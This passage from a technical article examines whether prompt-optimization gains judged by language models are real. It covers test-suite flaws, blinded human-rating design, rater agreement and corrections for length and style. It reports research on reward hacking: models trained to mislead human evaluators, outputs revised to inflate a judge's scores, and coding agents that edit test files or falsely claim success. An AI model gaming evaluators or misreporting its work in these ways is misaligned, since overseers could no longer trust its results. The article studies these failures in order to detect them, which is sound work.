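| Exactly right answers | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exactly right answers | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Outputs with no readable object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Outputs with no readable object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net rise in invalid citations (points) | 200 | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
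| Net rise in invalid citations (points) | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With the larger cap, every output was readable and citations were slightly better than the baseline's. MIPROv2 went from the least accurate optimizer at 200 tokens to the most accurate at 1,024, so a team that tests prompts under one cap and deploys them under another may choose the wrong optimizer.

Even with the larger cap, between 26% and 62% of the optimized prompts' outputs still opened with reasoning instead of the required format, compared with 3% for the baseline. The baseline usually wrapped the object in code-formatting marks, which also broke the strict rule. This made the strict count misleading at 200 tokens, where violations fell after optimization even though many more outputs contained no answer at all. The billing software could easily strip the marks, but it couldn't use a reply that stopped before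 the object began.

Reading the new prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they still contained the key phrase of each requirement in 61 of 63 cases, including the instruction to output only JSON.

Han and Kim tried two safeguards. The first was a filter that rejected any candidate with a net increase in violations. On HotpotQA, it rejected every optimized prompt, which eliminated the entire gain in accuracy. The second gave a score of zero during optimization to any output that broke a requirement, and it worked better for two of the optimizers. The share of GEPA's outputs in the strict format rose from 19% to 74%, while its accuracy fell from 0.536 to 0.474. TextGrad's accuracy fell further, from 0.517 to 0.377. MIPROv2 kept the baseline prompt in all six question-answering runs, possibly because the baseline itself scored close to zero under this rule.

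The rerun with the larger cap wasn't preregistered, but its result is so clear that this hardly weakens it. The narrow range of conditions is a bigger limitation, since one model did all the tasks, each search was short, and the damage appeared on one task of three. With the optimized prompts, the model was more accurate on SQuAD 2.0, produced no unreadable outputs and recognized unanswerable questions slightly more often.

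### Skill files for coding agents

Few researchers have tuned a coding prompt on a judge's scores and then checked it with hidden tests, though code seems ideal for this comparison. When tests are available, researchers usually optimize against them from the start. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) give a coding agent a metric and let it improve skill files on five benchmarks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) uses GEPA to improve a skill file so that the agent passes more tasks, as checked by each task's own verifier. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 1 for failing every test and 2 for code that won't run. The programs in Zhou's study came from choosing among outputs, not from rewriting a prompt.

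A preliminary trial by Kozyrev and colleagues comes closest to the missing experiment. To build each task, they undo a change that a project's maintainers had accepted and note which of the project's tests now fail. An agent then has to restore the behavior without seeing those tests. In the trial, on a JetBrains project called Tracy, they optimized skill files against several scores and then ran the resulting files on the same six tasks.

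Optimizing a file for the number of checkable facts raised its score on that measure from 0.18 to 0.49 on held-out tasks, but the agent solved two of the six tasks, the same as with the starting file. Another file, optimized for completeness and practical tone, improved from 0.30 to 0.39, and the agent solved one task. The agent also solved only one task with a file chosen by judges that read the file and checked whether the agent had followed it. A different judge, which saw only the agent's code, gave scores that rose from 0.046 to 0.075 on held-out tasks, even though that run had produced no advice.

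The last result is the most useful, because a file without advice can't have improved the agent's work. The others show that a file's score can rise a lot without any visible benefit, but they can't show harm, since the difference is a single task. Puzzlingly, Kozyrev and colleagues report that the fact-filled file led the agent to make no code changes on these tasks. If so, the two tasks it solved must have passed their tests without any changes.

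Even optimizing against hidden tests can give inconclusive results when tasks are scarce. In their main experiment, Kozyrev and colleagues compared each run with a run on the same task using an empty skill file. The hidden tests determined the winner unless an agent had edited the test files or falsely claimed success, and smaller differences, such as the length of the change, broke ties. Across three projects, the agent solved 43 of 69 held-out tasks with the empty file, 51 with GEPA's files and 44 with SkillOpt's. No difference within a project was statistically significant. The six optimization runs cost about $2,000, and each project's history yielded only 100 to 131 usable tasks, so a team can't easily get more conclusive results.

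Teams without tests sometimes ask a model to write them. *OpenSkill* (2026) builds skills using tests that a separate model writes from the task description alone. The verdicts of these tests had a correlation of only 0.24 with those of the real hidden tests. The model wrote a median of 3.4 times as many tests as humans did, but the extra ones mostly checked output format, data types and boundary cases. Although such tests run as programs, they depend on a model's guess about what the task requires, so an optimizer that uses them still needs a separate verified measure.

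### What a pass verifies

A passing test shows that the output did what the test's author required, on the cases the author chose. Like a judge, a test suite can therefore fail correct outputs and pass wrong ones, and these errors shrink measured gains. If a suite rejects 20% of correct outputs and passes 10% of wrong ones for both prompts, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 7.

Errors of this size can occur even in carefully prepared tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. For each one, a model reads a description of a fault and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Experienced engineers had screened the problems before release, and Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model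 often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set because the audit concentrated on suspicious cases, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One suite imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

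OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the flaws make tasks too easy to pass. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 4.1%.

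Bad tests can distort a prompt comparison, because one prompt may help the model pass them more than the other does. OpenAI describes a task whose tests required a parameter that its description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added the parameter. A rewritten prompt that told the model to recall later versions of the project could raise the pass rate without making the model any better at fixing unfamiliar code. Similarly, some IFEval-Hard requests passed because the optimizer had made them more restrictive.

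Sound tests can still leave out much of what people want from code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that the share of problems with an acceptable fix was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share with a fix that passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or failed to solve the problem.

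The maintainers had no automatic checks to help them, and the models couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The gap alone also doesn't cast doubt on measured gains, since a constant gap would cancel out when one score is subtracted from another.

But the gap varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the share of problems with a fix that maintainers would accept hardly rose. Many of the newly passing fixes had poor code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on only three more problems, and its main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. These results compare models, and rewritten prompts may behave differently. Still, a team that rewrites a prompt to get cleaner code can't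 use the pass rate to tell whether it worked, and will need people to read the code.

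## Checking gains with blinded human ratings

Human ratings can cover qualities that tests leave out, but they are easily biased. Raters who know which reply came from the new prompt may favor it, and hurried raters may score confident-sounding replies higher, as the judge does.

### Running the trial

Suppose the telephone company wants to know whether its new prompt produces clearer replies. A sound trial has these steps:

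1. Before anyone sees a result, the team writes down the question for raters, the number of inputs, the main comparison and how it will count ties.
2. It draws inputs at random from questions that the optimizer never saw.
3. It runs both prompts once on each input, with the same model and settings, and keeps whatever comes out. Replacing outputs that look poor would hide real failures.
4. It removes clues that customers will never see, such as markup that the website strips out. Any layout that customers will see stays, because it is part of the reply.
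5. A program labels the two replies A and B, in an order drawn afresh for each rater and input.
6. Several qualified raters, none of whom worked on either prompt, read each pair separately and choose A, B or a tie.
7. The judge compares the same pairs, so that the team has the judge's win rate and the raters' win rate on one scale.
8. The team reports both win rates, their margins of error and how often the raters agreed.

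Blinding keeps raters from favoring a prompt because it is new, but they can still favor the style of its replies. If every reply from the new prompt opens with an apology, raters will soon notice the pattern, and one who likes apologies may choose that reply every time.

*DistillNote* (2025), a study of ways to summarize hospital admission notes, uses much of this design. Two board-certified clinicians read each of 18 notes, then two unlabeled summaries of it in random order, and stated which they preferred for relevance, fabrication and usefulness for medical decisions. The language-model judge used the same three criteria, so different criteria can't explain any disagreement between the clinicians and the judge.

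Some studies instead ask people to check the judge's scores. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), raters saw each output with the score GPT had given it and judged 83% of the scores reasonable. But seeing a score of 7 can make it look reasonable, and a rater might have accepted an 8 for the same output, so this kind of check can't confirm a one-point gain.

*From Experience to Skill* (2026) avoids that problem. It tests a system that rewrites web content to make it more prominent in AI search answers, and three annotators scored 100 responses themselves. Their scores agreed strongly with the judge's. However, the sample mixed original and optimized responses, and a judge can rank such a mixture well while still overrating the optimized ones. (The senior engineers in Wahi's field report also rated code to calibrate a judge, not to measure a gain.)

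### How many comparisons it takes

Let $p$ be the new prompt's win rate, the share of inputs on which a rater prefers its output. If the prompts are equally good, $p$ is 0.5, and the share observed over $n$ inputs has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. At the 5% significance level, the observed share must lie more than 1.96 of these standard errors from 0.5. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true win rate must lie 0.842 of its own standard errors, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, beyond it. Solving for $n$ gives

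$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 783 comparisons, while 60% takes about 194 and 70% takes about 47. If a comparison takes five minutes and raters earn $25 an hour, 194 comparisons cost about $400 and 783 cost about $1,600, with one rater per comparison. Ties don't count toward these totals, so if raters call 40% of pairs ties, the team needs about 320 inputs to get 194 decisions.

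It is tempting to reach these totals by collecting many ratings of a few inputs. But all ratings of one input concern the same two outputs. If the new prompt's reply to one customer happens to contain a glaring mistake, ten raters may all reject it, and the team has still observed only one mistake. With $N$ inputs, $m$ ratings of each and a correlation $\rho$ between ratings of the same input, the ratings are worth about

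$$\frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. Twenty inputs with ten ratings each give 200 ratings, which looks like enough to detect a 60% win rate. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth only 36 comparisons, and no number of extra raters could bring that above 40.

The simplest remedy is to average the ratings for each input and analyze one number per input. By the formula, a fixed number of ratings is best spread over as many inputs as possible, with one rating each. However, the team needs several ratings of at least some inputs to measure agreement between raters. Ratings by the same person are also related, so the results of a trial with three raters may reflect their tastes more than customers' tastes, however many inputs they read.

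### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two raters each call 90% of replies relevant, they will agree on about 82% of replies even if they choose at random. *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

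Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each question raters answer, because pooling can hide serious disagreement. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts scored 30 outputs from an assistant for chemists. Kappa was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant had kept to its intended scope. Pooling all four gave a respectable-looking 0.54, partly because the raters tended to give higher scores to the same criteria.

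Much of the disagreement about scope came from the wording of the rubric. One expert marked a single output as falling short of the assistant's scope, while another marked 13 of the 30. A short pilot would expose a problem like this before the main trial. Granqvist and colleagues also showed five of the outputs twice, and the experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases. Differences in taste therefore can't explain all the disagreement between experts, since even the same expert sometimes scores the same output differently.

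Inconsistent ratings pull a win rate toward 50%. If the new prompt's reply is better on 60% of inputs and worse on the rest, and a rater spots the better reply 80% of the time, the expected win rate is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 194 to about 543. Like random errors in an answer key, this inconsistency hides real gains but doesn't create false ones. Rating errors are more dangerous when raters agree with one another because the same feature has misled them all.

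### Essays revised to please a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early blinded test of judge-guided writing in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They revised individual essays rather than optimizing a reusable prompt, starting with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, a language model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and gave written advice, then the same model, playing the author, revised the essay.

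Pan and colleagues recruited 23 raters with a humanities background who had passed a trial on essays of known quality. Three raters scored each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. The essays came in shuffled order, and no rater saw two essays from the same chain of revisions.

When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed far above the raters', whose scores fell after the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. On depth, detail and style, the raters' scores leveled off after one revision or declined in later ones. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the raters' scores were rising by the end. Both models are now several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current judges.

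The cause of the inflation matters more for prompt optimization. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human raters' scores. The inflation was clear when the judge and the author model had seen the same number of earlier rounds. It was not statistically significant when they had seen different numbers, though with only 23 essays in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and the author model to misread the rubric in the same way.

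A prompt optimizer's judge normally scores each output without such a history, so it should be less prone to this kind of inflation. But a prompt optimizer selects for high scores, whereas the essay loop moved on to the next revision whatever the score.

### Later blinded comparisons

Wu and colleagues asked ten graduate students to compare outputs from two judge-optimized prompts, one from their own Prompt Duel Optimizer and one from the method of Xiang and colleagues. The task was answering questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with reference answers. The students compared outputs on 20 inputs, with the prompts hidden and the order randomized. On average, 87% of them preferred the output that a Llama judge had scored higher.

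This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't measure a gain. Wu and colleagues chose inputs on which the judge's scores differed, and they didn't include a baseline prompt. Agreement also doesn't show which prompt won. If the judge had favored each prompt on ten inputs, raters who agreed with it every time would have produced a tie. The students may also have had trouble checking accuracy, because they saw only the question and the two outputs, while the judge had a reference answer.

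Wu and colleagues compared the two methods' average scores on one type of question, using ten prompts from each. Llama gave their method an average of 4.68 out of 5 and the other 4.50. Four judges from other companies also scored their method higher on the same saved outputs, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Because the lead is small and both averages are close to the maximum, Llama probably gave many pairs of outputs the same score. The human test excluded such pairs.

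*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports blinded comparisons by four language-model judges alongside those by a group of non-expert raters. But both groups compared a model before and after training, rather than two prompts.

| Verdict of the majority | Trained model wins | Tie | Original model wins | Trained model's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
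| Judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Human raters | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 85% |

The raters chose the trained model less often than the judges did (50.7% compared with 63.3%), but they also chose the original less often, because they declared more ties. If ties are dropped, the human result is slightly stronger than the judges'. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained model's win rate is 71% with the raters and 75% with the judges. Most of the improvement survived either way. Reporting only the drop from 63.3% to 50.7% would have made the gain look much less secure, so the team should decide in advance how to count ties.

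*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes a blinded comparison of one-line patient summaries written by a model and by physicians. Raters scored the model's summaries higher for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. However, a comparison with physicians can't show how much the model's prompt contributed.

None of these trials compares a judge-optimized prompt with its own baseline. They show that human raters sometimes confirm a judge's preference for improved outputs, but not how often gains from prompt optimization survive.

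### When outputs persuade the raters too

A human trial can also confirm a false gain if the optimized outputs persuade people the same way they persuade the judge. Even a one-sentence change to a prompt can have this effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) added instructions to the inputs of several language models. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions then marked errors in the outputs. The researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

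The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They also got one comparison backwards, finding more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in those written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer. A team that relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the cautious prompt made the model less accurate. But the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

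Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to a different question, and crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But checking a fact takes more work than noticing that an answer is off topic.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models whose weights were trained to raise human approval or an imitation of it. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version was trained against a reward model built for this task, and another against a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests, which resembled the tests people wrote themselves.

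For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the original or the trained model had written each answer. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 programmers had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
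| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that both models got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model answering the easier questions correctly and leaving only harder ones in the calculation. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

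Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training behind these results had serious flaws. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not identify the right answer. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

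Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the reward was rising at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement.

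The critics didn't repeat the human ratings, and they criticize the training, not how the evaluators judged the answers. Wen and colleagues' results are still good evidence that people under time pressure can approve more wrong answers from an optimized model, but weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Zhou's math experiment also left little room for accuracy to improve.

### Making raters harder to mislead

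Giving evaluators more time should help. They had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, far too little to read them carefully. The correct answers in that dataset came from three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer these questions when they have time to read. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their results don't show how much more time or skill would help.

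Experts can catch errors that other raters miss, as METR's maintainers did with code that had passed its tests. But experts cost more, so a team that uses them may rate too few inputs to detect the gain. The team could reserve experts for questions that need expertise, such as whether a medical summary is correct.

Raters also need the sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that someone has to check the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that preference collection often skips this expensive step. The telephone company should show raters the customer's bill with the two replies. Even a rater who looked up a quotation could still come away with the wrong answer, because some of the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' study selectively quoted real fragments of the passage.

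Asking about correctness separately from preference makes errors harder to overlook. When Hosking and colleagues analyzed overall quality scores, refusals to answer lowered them most, while factual errors affected them much less. Putting separate questions on one form doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rater's poor first impression of a response can affect every rating. In the same study, crowdworkers marked off-topic answers as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. It is safer to use separate groups of raters for correctness and preference, as Hosking and colleagues did for errors and overall quality.

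Raters need a separate question about omissions, because missing facts are easy to overlook. Language-model judges are poor at noticing them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge that checked clinical notes fact by fact found 21 of 131 omissions, and optimizing its prompt raised that to only 22. Another judge went from 17 to 11 after optimization. If a new prompt shortens replies by leaving things out, such a judge may well miss the omissions. Raters could list the facts that a reply should contain before they read either version. Zhou's judge became much harder to mislead when it had to commit to its own answer first, and the same precaution may help people.

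The team can also test its raters by measuring how often they accept wrong replies from each prompt on a sample of questions with known answers. If they accept 30% of the baseline's wrong replies and 50% of the new prompt's, some of their preference for the new prompt probably comes from its replies being more persuasive.

### When preference is the goal

For some tasks, such as making the telephone company's replies friendlier, the team's goal is to produce what people prefer. The raters should then be customers or people much like them. Experts may be worse raters here, because an engineer might enjoy a technical explanation that confuses most customers.

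When a reply can be pleasant but wrong, preference is only a proxy for correctness. A customer may like a reply that says a payment is due on Friday, then pay a late fee because it was due on Wednesday. Evaluators should check amounts and dates against the billing records. Legal or medical advice may have no such record, so the closest substitute is to have experts carefully judge whether it is correct, with the sources and enough time to read them.

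Many prompts serve both aims. The company could set a margin in advance, reject any new prompt that gets fewer bills right than the baseline by more than that margin, and use customers' preferences to choose among the rest.

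## Telling better substance from greater appeal to the judge

Billing records and careful raters can show that a judge-scored gain is false, but they don't show what the judge was responding to. A team that plans to keep optimizing needs to know this, because the next search will exploit the same weakness. In each check below, the team changes one thing about the outputs, the prompt or the judge, keeps the rest fixed, and measures how the gain changes. These checks need few verified labels, and some need none. Without labels, they can only narrow down the explanation, because a judge's score never proves that an answer is correct.

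### Adjusting for length and formatting

Judges tend to favor long answers, and optimized prompts often produce them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this preference in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The correction estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

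They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a new output of length $\ell_1$ and a baseline output of length $\ell_0$,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{new output preferred}) = \theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_1-\ell_0}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues set the two lengths equal, which removes the middle term, and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

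They could estimate each instruction's difficulty because they had answers from more than 120 models. A team comparing two prompts has only one comparison per input, so it would drop the difficulty term and estimate only $\theta$ and $\phi$. Suppose the telephone company gets $\theta = 0.1$ and $\phi = 0.8$. The judge then prefers the new reply with probability 0.67 when it is one standard deviation longer, but only 0.52 when the two replies are equally long, so most of the new prompt's advantage is associated with length.

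Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, apply the same idea to human votes. On Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The usual analysis gives each model a strength $\beta$, and style control adds a term for each style feature:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \text{ beats } B) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \delta_k z_k.$$

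The features $z_k$ are differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length, so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts as 0.33, and that between 500 and 520 as 0.02. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

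Both methods can adjust away real quality, because the new prompt causes the extra length and some of the prompt's benefit may depend on that length. If the company's new replies are longer because they explain the late fee, the adjustment subtracts the value of the explanation along with the effect of any padding. Li and colleagues mention step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. A small adjusted gain therefore shows that the judge's preference is associated with length, but the longer answers may still be better.

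Choosing which features to adjust for raises the same problem. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the Chatbot Arena adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. Adjusting for these would be a mistake for a company that wants friendlier replies.

The regression also needs some inputs on which the new output is as short as the baseline's or shorter. If every new reply is longer, there are no equal-length pairs in the data, and the adjusted figure is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests this may have happened with one trained model, whose answers averaged 1,883 characters more than those of the model it started from. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate looked too high compared with its results on questions with known answers. The suggested remedy is to ask the models for shorter or longer answers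 so that the lengths overlap.

Selectively shortening answers can also inflate the length-adjusted win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, which is still far too high. A prompt that makes the model dismiss hard questions in one line could produce the same error by accident.

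Across models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is some evidence that it helps when comparing models, although the difference was not quite statistically significant and Chatbot Arena voters also favor long answers. It is weaker evidence that the adjustment helps when comparing two prompts for the same model, which may differ in only one or two ways.

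### Rewriting the outputs into one style

The team can also remove the style difference by having a separate model rewrite every output in the same plain style, without telling it which prompt produced each one. The team instructs this model to keep every claim, including the false ones, and to add nothing. The judge then scores the rewritten outputs with the same instructions as before.

If the 13-point gain at the telephone company falls to 3 points after rewriting, most of the gain depended on wording, tone or layout that the rewriter removed. If the gain stays at 13 points, the judge is responding to content. That content could still be more appealing without being better, because a false but convincing explanation of a charge will still be there after the style changes.

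The rewriter can spoil the comparison by changing the content. It might correct an amount in one reply and drop a due date from another. A strict word limit would also remove more from the longer replies, which repeats the main problem with length adjustment. The company should check the amounts and dates in the replies against the billing records before and after rewriting. If either prompt's accuracy changes, the rewriter has changed content as well as style.

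Rewriting in the other direction measures appeal more directly. The rewriter puts the baseline's replies into the style of the new prompt's replies without changing the facts. If the facts really do stay the same, any rise in the judge's score must come from style.

In a related experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded the change in a checklist-based reward. The experiment shows why the team also needs to know how much rewriting alone changes the score.

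| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it, keeping the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase moved the reward about as much as deleting the key advice did, so a one-point change after rewriting means very little. More importantly, a judge can be insensitive to style and still score poorly, since this one gave substantial credit for an item that the answer merely mentioned. A team can test its own judge with such edits before starting a search. If deleting the amount due barely lowers a reply's score, optimizing for that score will do little to keep the amount in.

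### A placebo prompt

A *placebo prompt* adds only the optimized prompt's stylistic instructions to the baseline prompt. For the telephone company, it might ask for an apology, headings and a closing summary but leave out the new rules on refunds and late fees. The team runs the baseline, placebo and optimized prompts on the same held-out inputs with the same model, then scores all the outputs with both the judge and the verified measure.

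If the optimized prompt raises the judge's score by 13 points, the placebo raises it by 9, and the placebo gets no more bills right than the baseline, then style alone can account for 9 of the 13 points. The other 4 don't necessarily reflect better substance, because the new rules may also make wrong replies more convincing, for instance by having them cite a company policy.

A test by Dubois and colleagues comes close to this design. They added "Answer with as much detail as possible" to the instructions of several models. This sentence contains no knowledge of any task. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred each model's answers to the baseline's, before and after length adjustment.

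| Model | Standard (%) | Asked for detail (%) | Standard, adjusted (%) | Asked for detail, adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo supplied the baseline answers, so its standard win rate is 50% by definition. Adding one sentence to its prompt raised that to 64%, and an optimizer that found such a prompt would seem to have done well. The models and judge are old, so the size of the effect may be different now, but any team can repeat the test on its own judge in an afternoon.

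The adjusted columns show why a placebo needs a verified measure. Length adjustment removed nearly all the gain for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, about half for the older GPT-4, and less than that for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The remaining gain could be a real benefit of more detailed answers or appeal that the adjustment missed, and AlpacaEval's scores can't distinguish the two because it has no answer key.

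Some instructions look stylistic but change the substance. "Show how you arrived at the total" affects the layout of a reply but also makes the model add up the bill before answering. If the placebo raises accuracy, that part of its gain is real. Sorting instructions into style and substance takes judgment, so someone who hasn't seen the scores should do it. For doubtful instructions, the team can run two placebos, one with them and one without.

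In Wahi's contract-review system, a rewritten prompt made every explanation open with a fixed preamble. The placebo would have been the old prompt plus the preamble, and running it would have shown how much of the jump in the judge's pass rate came from the preamble alone.

If a placebo doesn't raise the score, the judge may not be swayed by style, or the test may be too weak to show that it is. The team can find out which by planting a bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and trained a model on the total. They knew what the bonus rewarded, so they could see when the model began to exploit it. The team could similarly optimize prompts against a biased judge and see whether the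 team's own checks detect the planted feature. This only works if the optimizer can find the feature, and in two of Wang and colleagues' eight experiments, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

### Removing instructions one at a time

The placebo tests all the stylistic instructions together. To find out what each instruction contributes, the team can remove only that instruction from the optimized prompt and measure the drop in both the judge's score and the verified measure. Here are invented results for prompt D, the rewrite that raised the telephone company's accuracy from 60% to 73%.

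| Version of prompt D | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83% | 73% |
| Without the rule on refunds | 77% | 64% |
| Without the apology | 79% | 73% |
| Without the headings | 83% | 73% |
| Without the closing summary | 83% | 73% |
| Without the headings and the summary | 80% | 73% |

The refund rule improves accuracy. The apology raises the judge's score by 4 points but brings no improvement measurable against the billing records. Removing only the headings or only the summary appears to make no difference, but removing both lowers the score by 3 points, because either one is enough to make a reply look organized. Adding each instruction to the baseline prompt by itself would reveal these effects. Because instructions can overlap, their separate effects needn't add up to the total gain.

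The largest of ten drops is probably partly due to chance, as is the winning score in a search, so the team should repeat that comparison on new inputs. Testing the removal of each of ten instructions on 500 inputs already takes 5,500 outputs, including those from the complete prompt, so it makes sense to remove whole groups first and then split up only the groups that matter.

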